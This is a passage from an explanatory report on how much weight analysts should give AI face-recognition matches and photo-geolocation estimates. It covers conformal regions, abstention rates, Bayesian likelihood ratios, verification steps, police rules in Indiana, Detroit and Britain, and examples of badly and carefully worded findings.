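Conformal prediction uses past errors to draw a region with a guaranteed average success rate. The method in *Provably Guaranteed Polytopic Uncertainty Quantification for SLAM* (2026), a robotics paper, also works for photographs. Suppose an analyst has 99 photographs with known locations and wants circles that contain the right place at least 90% of the time. The analyst runs the model on all 99, sorts the errors from smallest to largest, and takes the 90th, because 0.90 × (99 + 1) = 90. If that error is 620 km, the analyst draws a circle with a radius of 620 km around the estimate for each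 new photograph.

The guarantee holds only if the new photographs are like the 99, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. Circles based on sharp holiday pictures may miss the right place far more often on blurred stills. The 90% is also an average, so the circles might contain the right place for 99% of city streets and only 70% of fields. *Geometry-Aware Uncertainty Quantification via Conformal Prediction on Manifolds* (2026) addresses this unevenness by making regions on a sphere larger where prediction is harder.

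*Uncertainty quantification for probabilistic machine learning in earth observation using conformal prediction* (2024) warns that a guaranteed region may be too large to be useful. The median error of the strongest models in the *TimeSpot* tests was 893 km. A circle with that radius covers more than four times the area of metropolitan France and would contain the right place only about half the time. There doesn't seem to be a published test of conformal regions for current VLMs on ordinary photographs.

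### Do models decline when clues are missing?

Evaluating a geolocation system that can decline to answer requires two rates, which *Leveraging Selective Prediction for Reliable Image Geolocation* (2021) calls coverage (the share of photographs the system answers) and risk (the error rate among those answers). Suppose a model locates 60 of 100 photographs correctly. If it answers only the 50 with the highest confidence and gets 40 right, coverage falls from 100% to 50% and risk from 40% to 20%. If its confidence were unrelated to accuracy, risk would stay near 40% however many photographs it declined.

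Uncertainty scores can be nearly as unhelpful in retrieval systems, which match a photograph to others with known locations. In *Breaking Déjà Vu* (2026), the top match was wrong for 59% of the photographs in a dataset called AmsterTime. Filtering by uncertainty score at the chosen cut-offs kept 72% to 100% of the matches, and 46% to 59% of those were wrong. Having a separate VLM check the matches worked better. On three other datasets, Gemini and GPT-4.1 reduced the risk to between a half and a sixth of what the best conventional method achieved. These VLMs could check against a reference photograph supplied by retrieval, whereas the models in *GeoContext* had only a place name.

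VLMs are less reliable at deciding for themselves when to decline. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested this with questions about how objects are arranged in a scene, some of them unanswerable because something blocked the view. No model exceeded 55% on both precision (the share of its refusals that were justified) and recall (the share of unanswerable questions that it declined). These weren't geolocation questions, so the figures may not carry over.

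The wording of a prompt can greatly change how often a geolocation model names a building. When the *GeoContext* prompt allowed "unknown", 43.6% of answers didn't name one. When it required a guess, the share fell to 1.6%. Users are therefore better off explicitly allowing "unknown", because a model that has to name a building will nearly always do so. The paper doesn't show how many of the 43.6% would have been wrong, so it is unclear how well the models chose when to decline.

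## How much weight should an analyst give a face match or a location estimate?

An analyst who gets a name from a face search, or a yes from a location model, has to decide how far to change their mind. That depends on two numbers. The base rate is how likely the claim was before the system gave its output, and the likelihood ratio, as before, measures how strongly the output supports the claim. Bayes' rule combines them:

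posterior odds = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. A likelihood ratio of 8 raises those odds to 2, which is a chance of 2 ÷ (1 + 2), or 67%. If the base rate had been 1%, the same ratio would have raised it only to about 7%.

### A very poor still on which ten matchers agree

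Suppose an investigator has a still with about 5 pixels between the eyes and thinks there is a 10% chance that the man in it is in the gallery. Ten matchers all put the same person first. In the matcher-agreement experiment by Pangelinan and colleagues, with one gallery photograph per man, this happened in 27.7% of searches for enrolled men and 1.9% of searches for men who weren't enrolled. The likelihood ratio is 27.7 ÷ 1.9, or about 14.6, so:

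posterior odds = (0.10 ÷ 0.90) × 14.6 ≈ 1.62, a chance of about 62%

Counting searches gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such searches, 100 would be for men enrolled in the gallery, and the matchers would agree in about 28 of them. They would also agree in about 17 of the other 900, so roughly 28 of the 45 agreements would be for enrolled men.

The re-tuned threshold did much worse. It accepted 63.2% of enrolled men and 37.7% of the others, a ratio of only 1.7, so a match raises a prior probability of 10% to about 16%.

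The 62% and 16% are the chances that the man is somewhere in the gallery, but the search may still have named the wrong person. That error is rare when all ten matchers agree, so allowing for it lowers the 62% only to about 60% or 61%. It is much more common with the re-tuned threshold, and allowing for it there lowers the 16% to between 10% and 13%.

The same gallery gives likelihood ratios for better probes:

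| Probe | All ten matchers agree | Top candidate clears the re-tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Original | about 18 | about 200 |
| Moderate blur | about 33 | about 7 |
| 18 × 18 pixels | about 22 | about 6 |
| 14 × 14 pixels | about 15 | about 1.7 |

Agreement carries roughly the same weight at every image quality, but the weight of a score above the threshold falls by a factor of more than 100 as quality drops. An analyst who learned to trust high scores on good photographs will therefore trust them far too much on bad stills, even after someone has adjusted the threshold for the bad image.

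If the ten matchers disagree, the 10% chance that the man is enrolled drops only to about 8%, because they also disagreed in 72.3% of searches for enrolled men. A failed search on a poor still is therefore little reason to rule anyone out.

The 62% is imprecise. If the researchers used all 2,123 probes in non-mated searches, the 1.9% represents about 40 searches, and sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 54% to 69%. The ratio may also be lower in a police gallery of millions.

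The 10% base rate matters as much as the ratio. With a base rate of 1%, agreement gives 13%, and with 50% it gives 94%. Police could estimate the base rate by checking what share of the culprits they caught by other means already had a photograph in the gallery. It will probably be higher for repeat burglaries in one town than for a fraud by strangers passing through.

### How many live alerts are right?

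In a hypothetical live watchlist search, cameras film 100,000 passers-by, 10 of whom are on the watchlist. The software detects 90% of listed people and raises a false alert for one in 10,000 of the others. That gives nine correct alerts and about ten false ones, so slightly more than half the alerts are wrong.

In odds form, the base rate is about 1 to 10,000, and the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.0001 = 9,000. Multiplying them gives odds of 0.9, or 47%. A ratio of 9,000 is very strong evidence, but nearly everyone who walks past a camera is not on the list. Here is the same crowd with other false alert rates:

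| False alerts | Expected number of false alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 passers-by | 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 90% |
| 1 in 383,000 | 0.3 | 97% |

The top row corresponds to the upper limit in British guidance for immigration officers. False alerts should generally be 0.1% or lower, according to Biometric Update's *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement*. The article expresses the limit per 1,000 "comparisons", which I take to mean faces seen. In this crowd, most alerts from a system that only just met the limit would be wrong.

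The bottom row shows the rate Essex Police gave for their own system, one false match in 383,000 scans. The figure comes from an assessment mentioned in Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. One false match is too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the true rate could be as high as about one in 69,000.

The number of listed people who walk past matters just as much. If only one of the 100,000 were on the list, about 8% of alerts would be right instead of 47%, at the false alert rate of one in 10,000. If none were, every alert would be wrong, however good the software. The single false alert in the British railway trial fits this pattern. Police can raise the base rate by putting cameras where they have reason to expect listed people.

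### What is a location model's "yes" worth?

In *GeoContext*'s claim-checking task, Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted 93.5% of true location claims and 35.1% of false ones. Its acceptance of a claim therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 (93.5 ÷ 35.1), which would raise the probability that a claim is true from 50% to about 73%. A claim from an unreliable account that started at 20% would rise to only 40%.

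Its no is much stronger evidence. It rejected 6.5% of true claims and 64.9% of false ones, so a rejection is ten times as probable if the claim is false. The other models differ:

| Model | Chance after a yes, from 50% | Chance after a no, from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 73% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78% | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 70% | 41% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 62% | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% | 35% |

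Opus seldom accepts anything, so its acceptances deserve slightly more weight than Gemini's, and its rejections deserve much less.

These averages cover false claims up to 6 km from the camera. If a claimed location starts with a 50% chance of being correct, a yes from Gemini raises that to only about 54% when the alternative is the next street, but to about 83% when the alternative is 3 to 6 km away. An analyst should therefore ask which other places are plausible before deciding how much weight to give a yes.

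A yes from both Gemini and Opus would raise a 50% probability to about 91% if their errors were independent. They probably aren't, since both models are given the same picture, and a street that resembles the claimed one could lead both to a wrong yes.

### In what order should an analyst check a face match?

The order matters because seeing a candidate's face can influence how an analyst interprets everything that comes after it. Some of these steps are supported by experiments, while others rest mainly on professional practice.

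1. **Judge the probe before seeing any candidates.** The analyst writes down which features are visible, what covers the face and whether anyone has edited the image. Someone who has already seen a candidate can too easily blame blur for every difference. Tests show that poor images cause errors, but there doesn't seem to be an experiment on whether writing the assessment first prevents false identifications.

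2. **Ask whether the person could be in the gallery.** If the gallery holds only local mugshots and the culprit may never have had an arrest, most searches will be non-mated. The calculation above shows how much this matters. The estimate itself is a matter of judgement unless the police have kept records.

3. **Record the gallery, the rank and the other photographs.** A note should give the number of people searched, the length of the candidate list, the candidate's rank and score, and where their other photographs ranked. The rank experiments described earlier support including the last item.

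4. **List the differences.** Any candidate will resemble the probe, so a difference is more informative than a similarity if age, angle, lighting or blur can't explain it. This step comes from forensic practice. A second reviewer who doesn't know the first one's answer should make a separate list.

5. **Look for evidence that doesn't come from the face.** This includes fingerprints, phone records, work shifts, height and tattoos. No experiment has compared these checks after face searches, but the wrongful arrests show what happens when police skip them.

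The fifth step can outweigh all the others. Suppose a candidate has a 60% chance of being the culprit, which is odds of 1.5, but his employer's records place him in another state at the time. If 1% of guilty men and 50% of innocent men could produce such records, the ratio is 0.02, and the chance falls to about 3%. Suppose instead that his bank card was used next door to the crime ten minutes earlier. If that would be true of 20% of guilty men and 0.1% of innocent men, the ratio is 200, and the chance rises above 99%.

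### In what order should an analyst check a location?

Before asking a model where a picture was taken, the analyst should check whether the picture contains any evidence of its location. *GeoContext* had a person and a separate vision model independently review 429 street photographs. The person rejected 65 that the vision model had accepted, often because nothing in the frame identified a location. The vision model rated a sharp photograph of a blank wall highly. It also flagged only six of the nine photographs on which a vehicle camera had printed GPS coordinates. A person should therefore also check for overlaid text, because a model that reads coordinates off the picture hasn't recognised the place.

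The next step is to ask the model without a hint and save the answer. The evidence that this improves accuracy is mixed, because nearby hints helped most models in the *GeoContext* test. At easy sites, after a correction for how the researchers had sorted the sites, only Gemini was clearly less accurate with a nearby hint, by 8.4 percentage points. But an answer given with a hint may simply repeat it, so it can't confirm the hint. If the analyst adds the hint only in a second conversation, the first answer remains separate evidence.

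Asking the model again in new conversations shows whether it names one place or several. This is mainly useful for finding alternatives to check, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

The analyst then checks each of the model's reasons, such as whether a road marking occurs only in the country the model named. The studies that found invented clues didn't measure how many wrong locations this check would catch. In the GIJN article, Bellingcat advises against relying solely on these models' answers, because even the best models sometimes confidently give the wrong location.

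An analyst can confirm a location estimate by comparing the photograph with satellite or street-level images of the proposed spot. Fixed features such as road junctions, rooflines and the spacing of windows are the most useful. If two objects line up in the photograph, such as a church tower directly behind a chimney, the camera was somewhere on the line through both. A second aligned pair gives another line, and the camera was where the two lines cross. In open country, the analyst can compare the outline of the hills with an elevation model.

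A handful of matching features may be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a photograph shows five features, each found at one street corner in ten. If the features are independent, all five occur together at one corner in 100,000. That would be convincing if someone had named the corner in advance. But if the analyst searched a region with 100,000 corners, about one wrong corner would be expected to match by chance, so a matching corner has only about an even chance of being the right one. Three more independent matching features of the same kind would raise the odds to about 1,000 to 1. Face search has the same problem with look-alikes, and in both cases the analyst can address it by checking details that the search didn't use.

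Shadows provide a check that doesn't depend on what the buildings look like. The sun's height follows from the length of a shadow:

sun's height = arctan(height of the object ÷ length of its shadow)

At solar noon on the March equinox, the sun's angle above the horizon is 90 degrees minus the latitude, so a 2-metre post casts a shadow of about 2 metres in Milan and 3.5 metres in Oslo. A 5% error in measuring the Milan shadow moves the estimated latitude by about 155 km, so a rough measurement can rule out only distant places.

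Researchers have tested this kind of check more directly than most of the others. Besides the 2018 shadow method described earlier, *GeoContext* cites a system by Padilha and colleagues (2022) that learns whether a photograph fits its claimed time and place. The system raised accuracy at detecting altered timestamps from 59.0% to 81.1%. Investigators who compare photographs with satellite pictures by hand rely mostly on experience, and there don't seem to be published error rates for this method.

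### Which rules already require these checks?

Indiana police may not hold a lineup for a suspect they found through facial recognition unless they have "other evidence, in addition to the use of facial recognition technology", under the Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2026). The law took effect on 1 July 2025, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025). Another section of the Indiana Code (2026) lets a defendant use a police violation of the lineup rules to support a claim of mistaken identification.

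Suppose a weak face search leaves a candidate with a 10% chance of being the culprit. If a witness then picks him from a lineup, and the pick has a likelihood ratio of 2.7, as in the student lineups with the largest gallery, the chance rises only to 23%. If police first find independent evidence with a ratio of 20, the chance is 69% before the lineup and 86% after the witness picks him. The order of the evidence doesn't change the final probability, but under the rule most innocent candidates would never reach a lineup, because police would find no other evidence against them.

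Argueta and colleagues list nine wrongful arrests in which a witness picked the wrong person after a face search, and think a law like Indiana's might have prevented many of the known cases. They cite American Psychological Association guidelines that likewise recommend having evidence-based grounds for suspecting someone before putting that person in a lineup. Indiana's section doesn't specify how strong the other evidence must be, and it covers only lineups, so it wouldn't stop an arrest based directly on a match.

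Detroit's rules go further. They come from the settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit, set out in the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024). The city didn't admit liability, but the court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

Detroit police may run facial recognition searches only on still images, and only in cases of homicide, sexual assault, robbery, aggravated assault or first-degree home invasion. Before the search, an examiner must describe the probe's quality on a form and refuse an unsuitable image. If the search produces a lead, a second examiner and a supervisor must approve it. The report on the lead must show the original probe and any edited version, and list features that could make the result unreliable. It must give the date of the candidate's photograph and the number and dates of that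 person's other photographs in the database. The report goes with any warrant request, so a judge can see how the police got the name.

Before a lineup, a supervisor must confirm that reliable, independent evidence links the suspect to the crime. Only people who saw the culprit in person may view the lineup, which would have excluded the security consultant in Williams's case. An officer who doesn't know which photograph shows the suspect presents them one by one, and the witness records how confident they are.

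The lineup also can't include the photograph that the face search found. This removes less risk than it seems to, because a look-alike will probably resemble the perpetrator in other photographs too. Police used a different photograph of Porcha Woodruff, and the victim still picked her.

In Detroit, a face match and a lineup pick together aren't enough for an arrest. The detective must document independent evidence and get approval from two supervisory officials before requesting a warrant, according to the ACLU (2024). Police and prosecutors must also tell defence lawyers about the use of face recognition, as Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports.

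Rules differ even within the state. The Michigan State Police treat a facial recognition result only as an investigative lead, not as probable cause for an arrest. But they let officers use criminal mugshots for the suspect and the fillers in a photo lineup.

Britain has no comprehensive law on facial recognition searches with stored images, according to HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*. HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, made 16 recommendations after finding that some less experienced investigators didn't understand that they had to corroborate a possible match. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that police make more than 300,000 requests for such searches a year. About a third of officers didn't know that a match doesn't meet the legal standard for identification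 evidence. Nearly two-thirds of respondents to a government survey couldn't recall any training on face recognition in the past year, though only 13% of eligible database users took part.

After a live alert, a British officer must still form reasonable grounds for an arrest and follow College of Policing guidance, according to the government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*. The Home Office (2026) has separate guidance for staff who handle internal requests to search passport and immigration photographs. The data protection regulator wants police forces to set image quality standards, which would support the first check above. Biometric Update reports that the government also plans a new law and a regulator with the power to pause deployments.

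Forensic examiners' own standards are more detailed about the comparison itself. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, whose guidelines many American examiners follow, recommends comparing faces feature by feature, using a set list. The examiner assesses the images, compares them, reaches a conclusion and has another examiner verify it. European forensic guidance favours likelihood ratios, so that the expert reports the strength of the evidence and leaves the base rate to the court. A detective who glances at a candidate list neither compares the faces feature by feature nor works out a likelihood ratio.

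For location estimates, the closest equivalent is the Berkeley Protocol, which the UN Human Rights Office and the University of California, Berkeley's Human Rights Center first published in 2020. It guides investigators in preserving online material, documenting their steps, and verifying the source, file and content. It is voluntary, and because it predates the current location models, it gives no figure for how much weight to give their estimates.

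### Do "lead only" rules work?

Many police forces tell officers that a face match is only a lead. The International Association of Chiefs of Police calls it "a strong clue, and nothing more". People disagree about whether this warning changes what officers do.

In September 2019, Detroit adopted a policy of treating a face match only as a lead. The mayor, the police chief and the county prosecutor said the policy would have prevented the arrests of Williams and Michael Oliver, according to BridgeDetroit's *10 things Detroiters should know about DPD's facial recognition policy*. The police department later pointed out that the policy also required three independent approvals. But police arrested Woodruff in 2023 under that policy, after three people had reviewed the match.

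The ACLU argues that the warnings have failed and that the best solution is a ban, which more than 20 US jurisdictions had adopted by 2024. It cites two more cases. Louisiana police obtained a warrant against Randal Quran Reid, who had never been to the state, based solely on a false match from Clearview AI, although their contract with the company required further research. He spent nearly a week in jail. In Indiana, a detective obtained a warrant by writing that he had used Clearview to "positively identify" a woman. The account of that case mentions no lineup, so Indiana's new limit might not have prevented the warrant.

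The argument for lead-only rules is that wrongful arrests show only the times the rules failed. When an officer heeds the warning that a match is only a lead and drops a weak one, nobody files a lawsuit. West Fargo's police reportedly did this with the match to Angela Lipps. Nobody can say how often the warning works without a count of such decisions.

Still, the known cases are enough to show that a warning alone is a poor safeguard, because officers can satisfy it with just a lineup. Detroit's newer rules exclude that step and require documents that a supervisor or judge can check. These rules are better, but their effect on wrongful arrests is hard to measure because Detroit now runs so few searches. BridgeDetroit reports only nine in one recent year, one of which produced a lead.

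### What does a well-worded finding look like?

A report can turn a weak lead into an apparent identification with a few words. Here is an invented example of a badly worded finding:

> Facial recognition identified Daniel Reed as the robber with a 93% match. A witness confirmed the identification.

The 93% looks like a probability, and "identified" hides the fact that a person chose Reed from a list. "Confirmed" suggests that the witness provided independent evidence. A reader also can't tell how good the image was or whether the robber was in the gallery. A better version of the same finding might read:

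> We searched 410,000 mugshots with a still from the shop's camera. The still has about 15 pixels between the eyes, and a cap hides the hairline. The software ranked a 2019 photograph of Daniel Reed third out of 50. Its score of 93 is not a probability. Reed's two other photographs ranked 212th and 1,900th. We do not know whether the robber is in the database. Two examiners, working separately, found the nose and jaw similar but noted a possible difference in the left ear. A witness later picked Reed from a lineup, but we put him there because of the search, so the pick is not independent evidence. We have found nothing apart from his appearance that links him to the robbery. We have not yet checked where he was that evening.

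An arrest would be hard to justify from this version, and the next investigator would know what to do. The first version left out the low ranks of Reed's other photographs, which are a warning sign.

A laboratory that has a likelihood ratio needs to word it with particular care. In the ten-matcher example, it is correct to say "This result is 15 times as probable if the man is in the gallery as if he isn't", but "The man is 15 times as likely to be in the gallery as not" would be correct only if the base rate were 50%. With the 10% base rate used above, the odds were only 1.6 to 1.

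Location findings go wrong in similar ways. "AI analysis confirms that the photograph shows Port Ellery", to take an invented town, gives no radius and presents the model's guess as the proof. An analyst who has done the checks could write:

> The photographer probably stood within 20 metres of the junction of Harbour Road and Mill Lane in Port Ellery. The junction, the sea wall, the church tower and the spacing of the chimneys match satellite and street pictures from 2024. A kiosk in the photograph does not appear in those pictures, and we do not know when it was built. The shadows fit the claimed date and time, but would also fit other towns on this coast. We ran a model five times without a hint, and its output was Port Ellery four times and a different port once. We do not rely on that result. We ruled out the other port because its sea wall curves the opposite way.

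The kiosk belongs in the finding even though it weakens the case, because a dated picture of the junction that shows the kiosk would support the location and narrow down the date. If the kiosk was never there, the analyst has the wrong junction.
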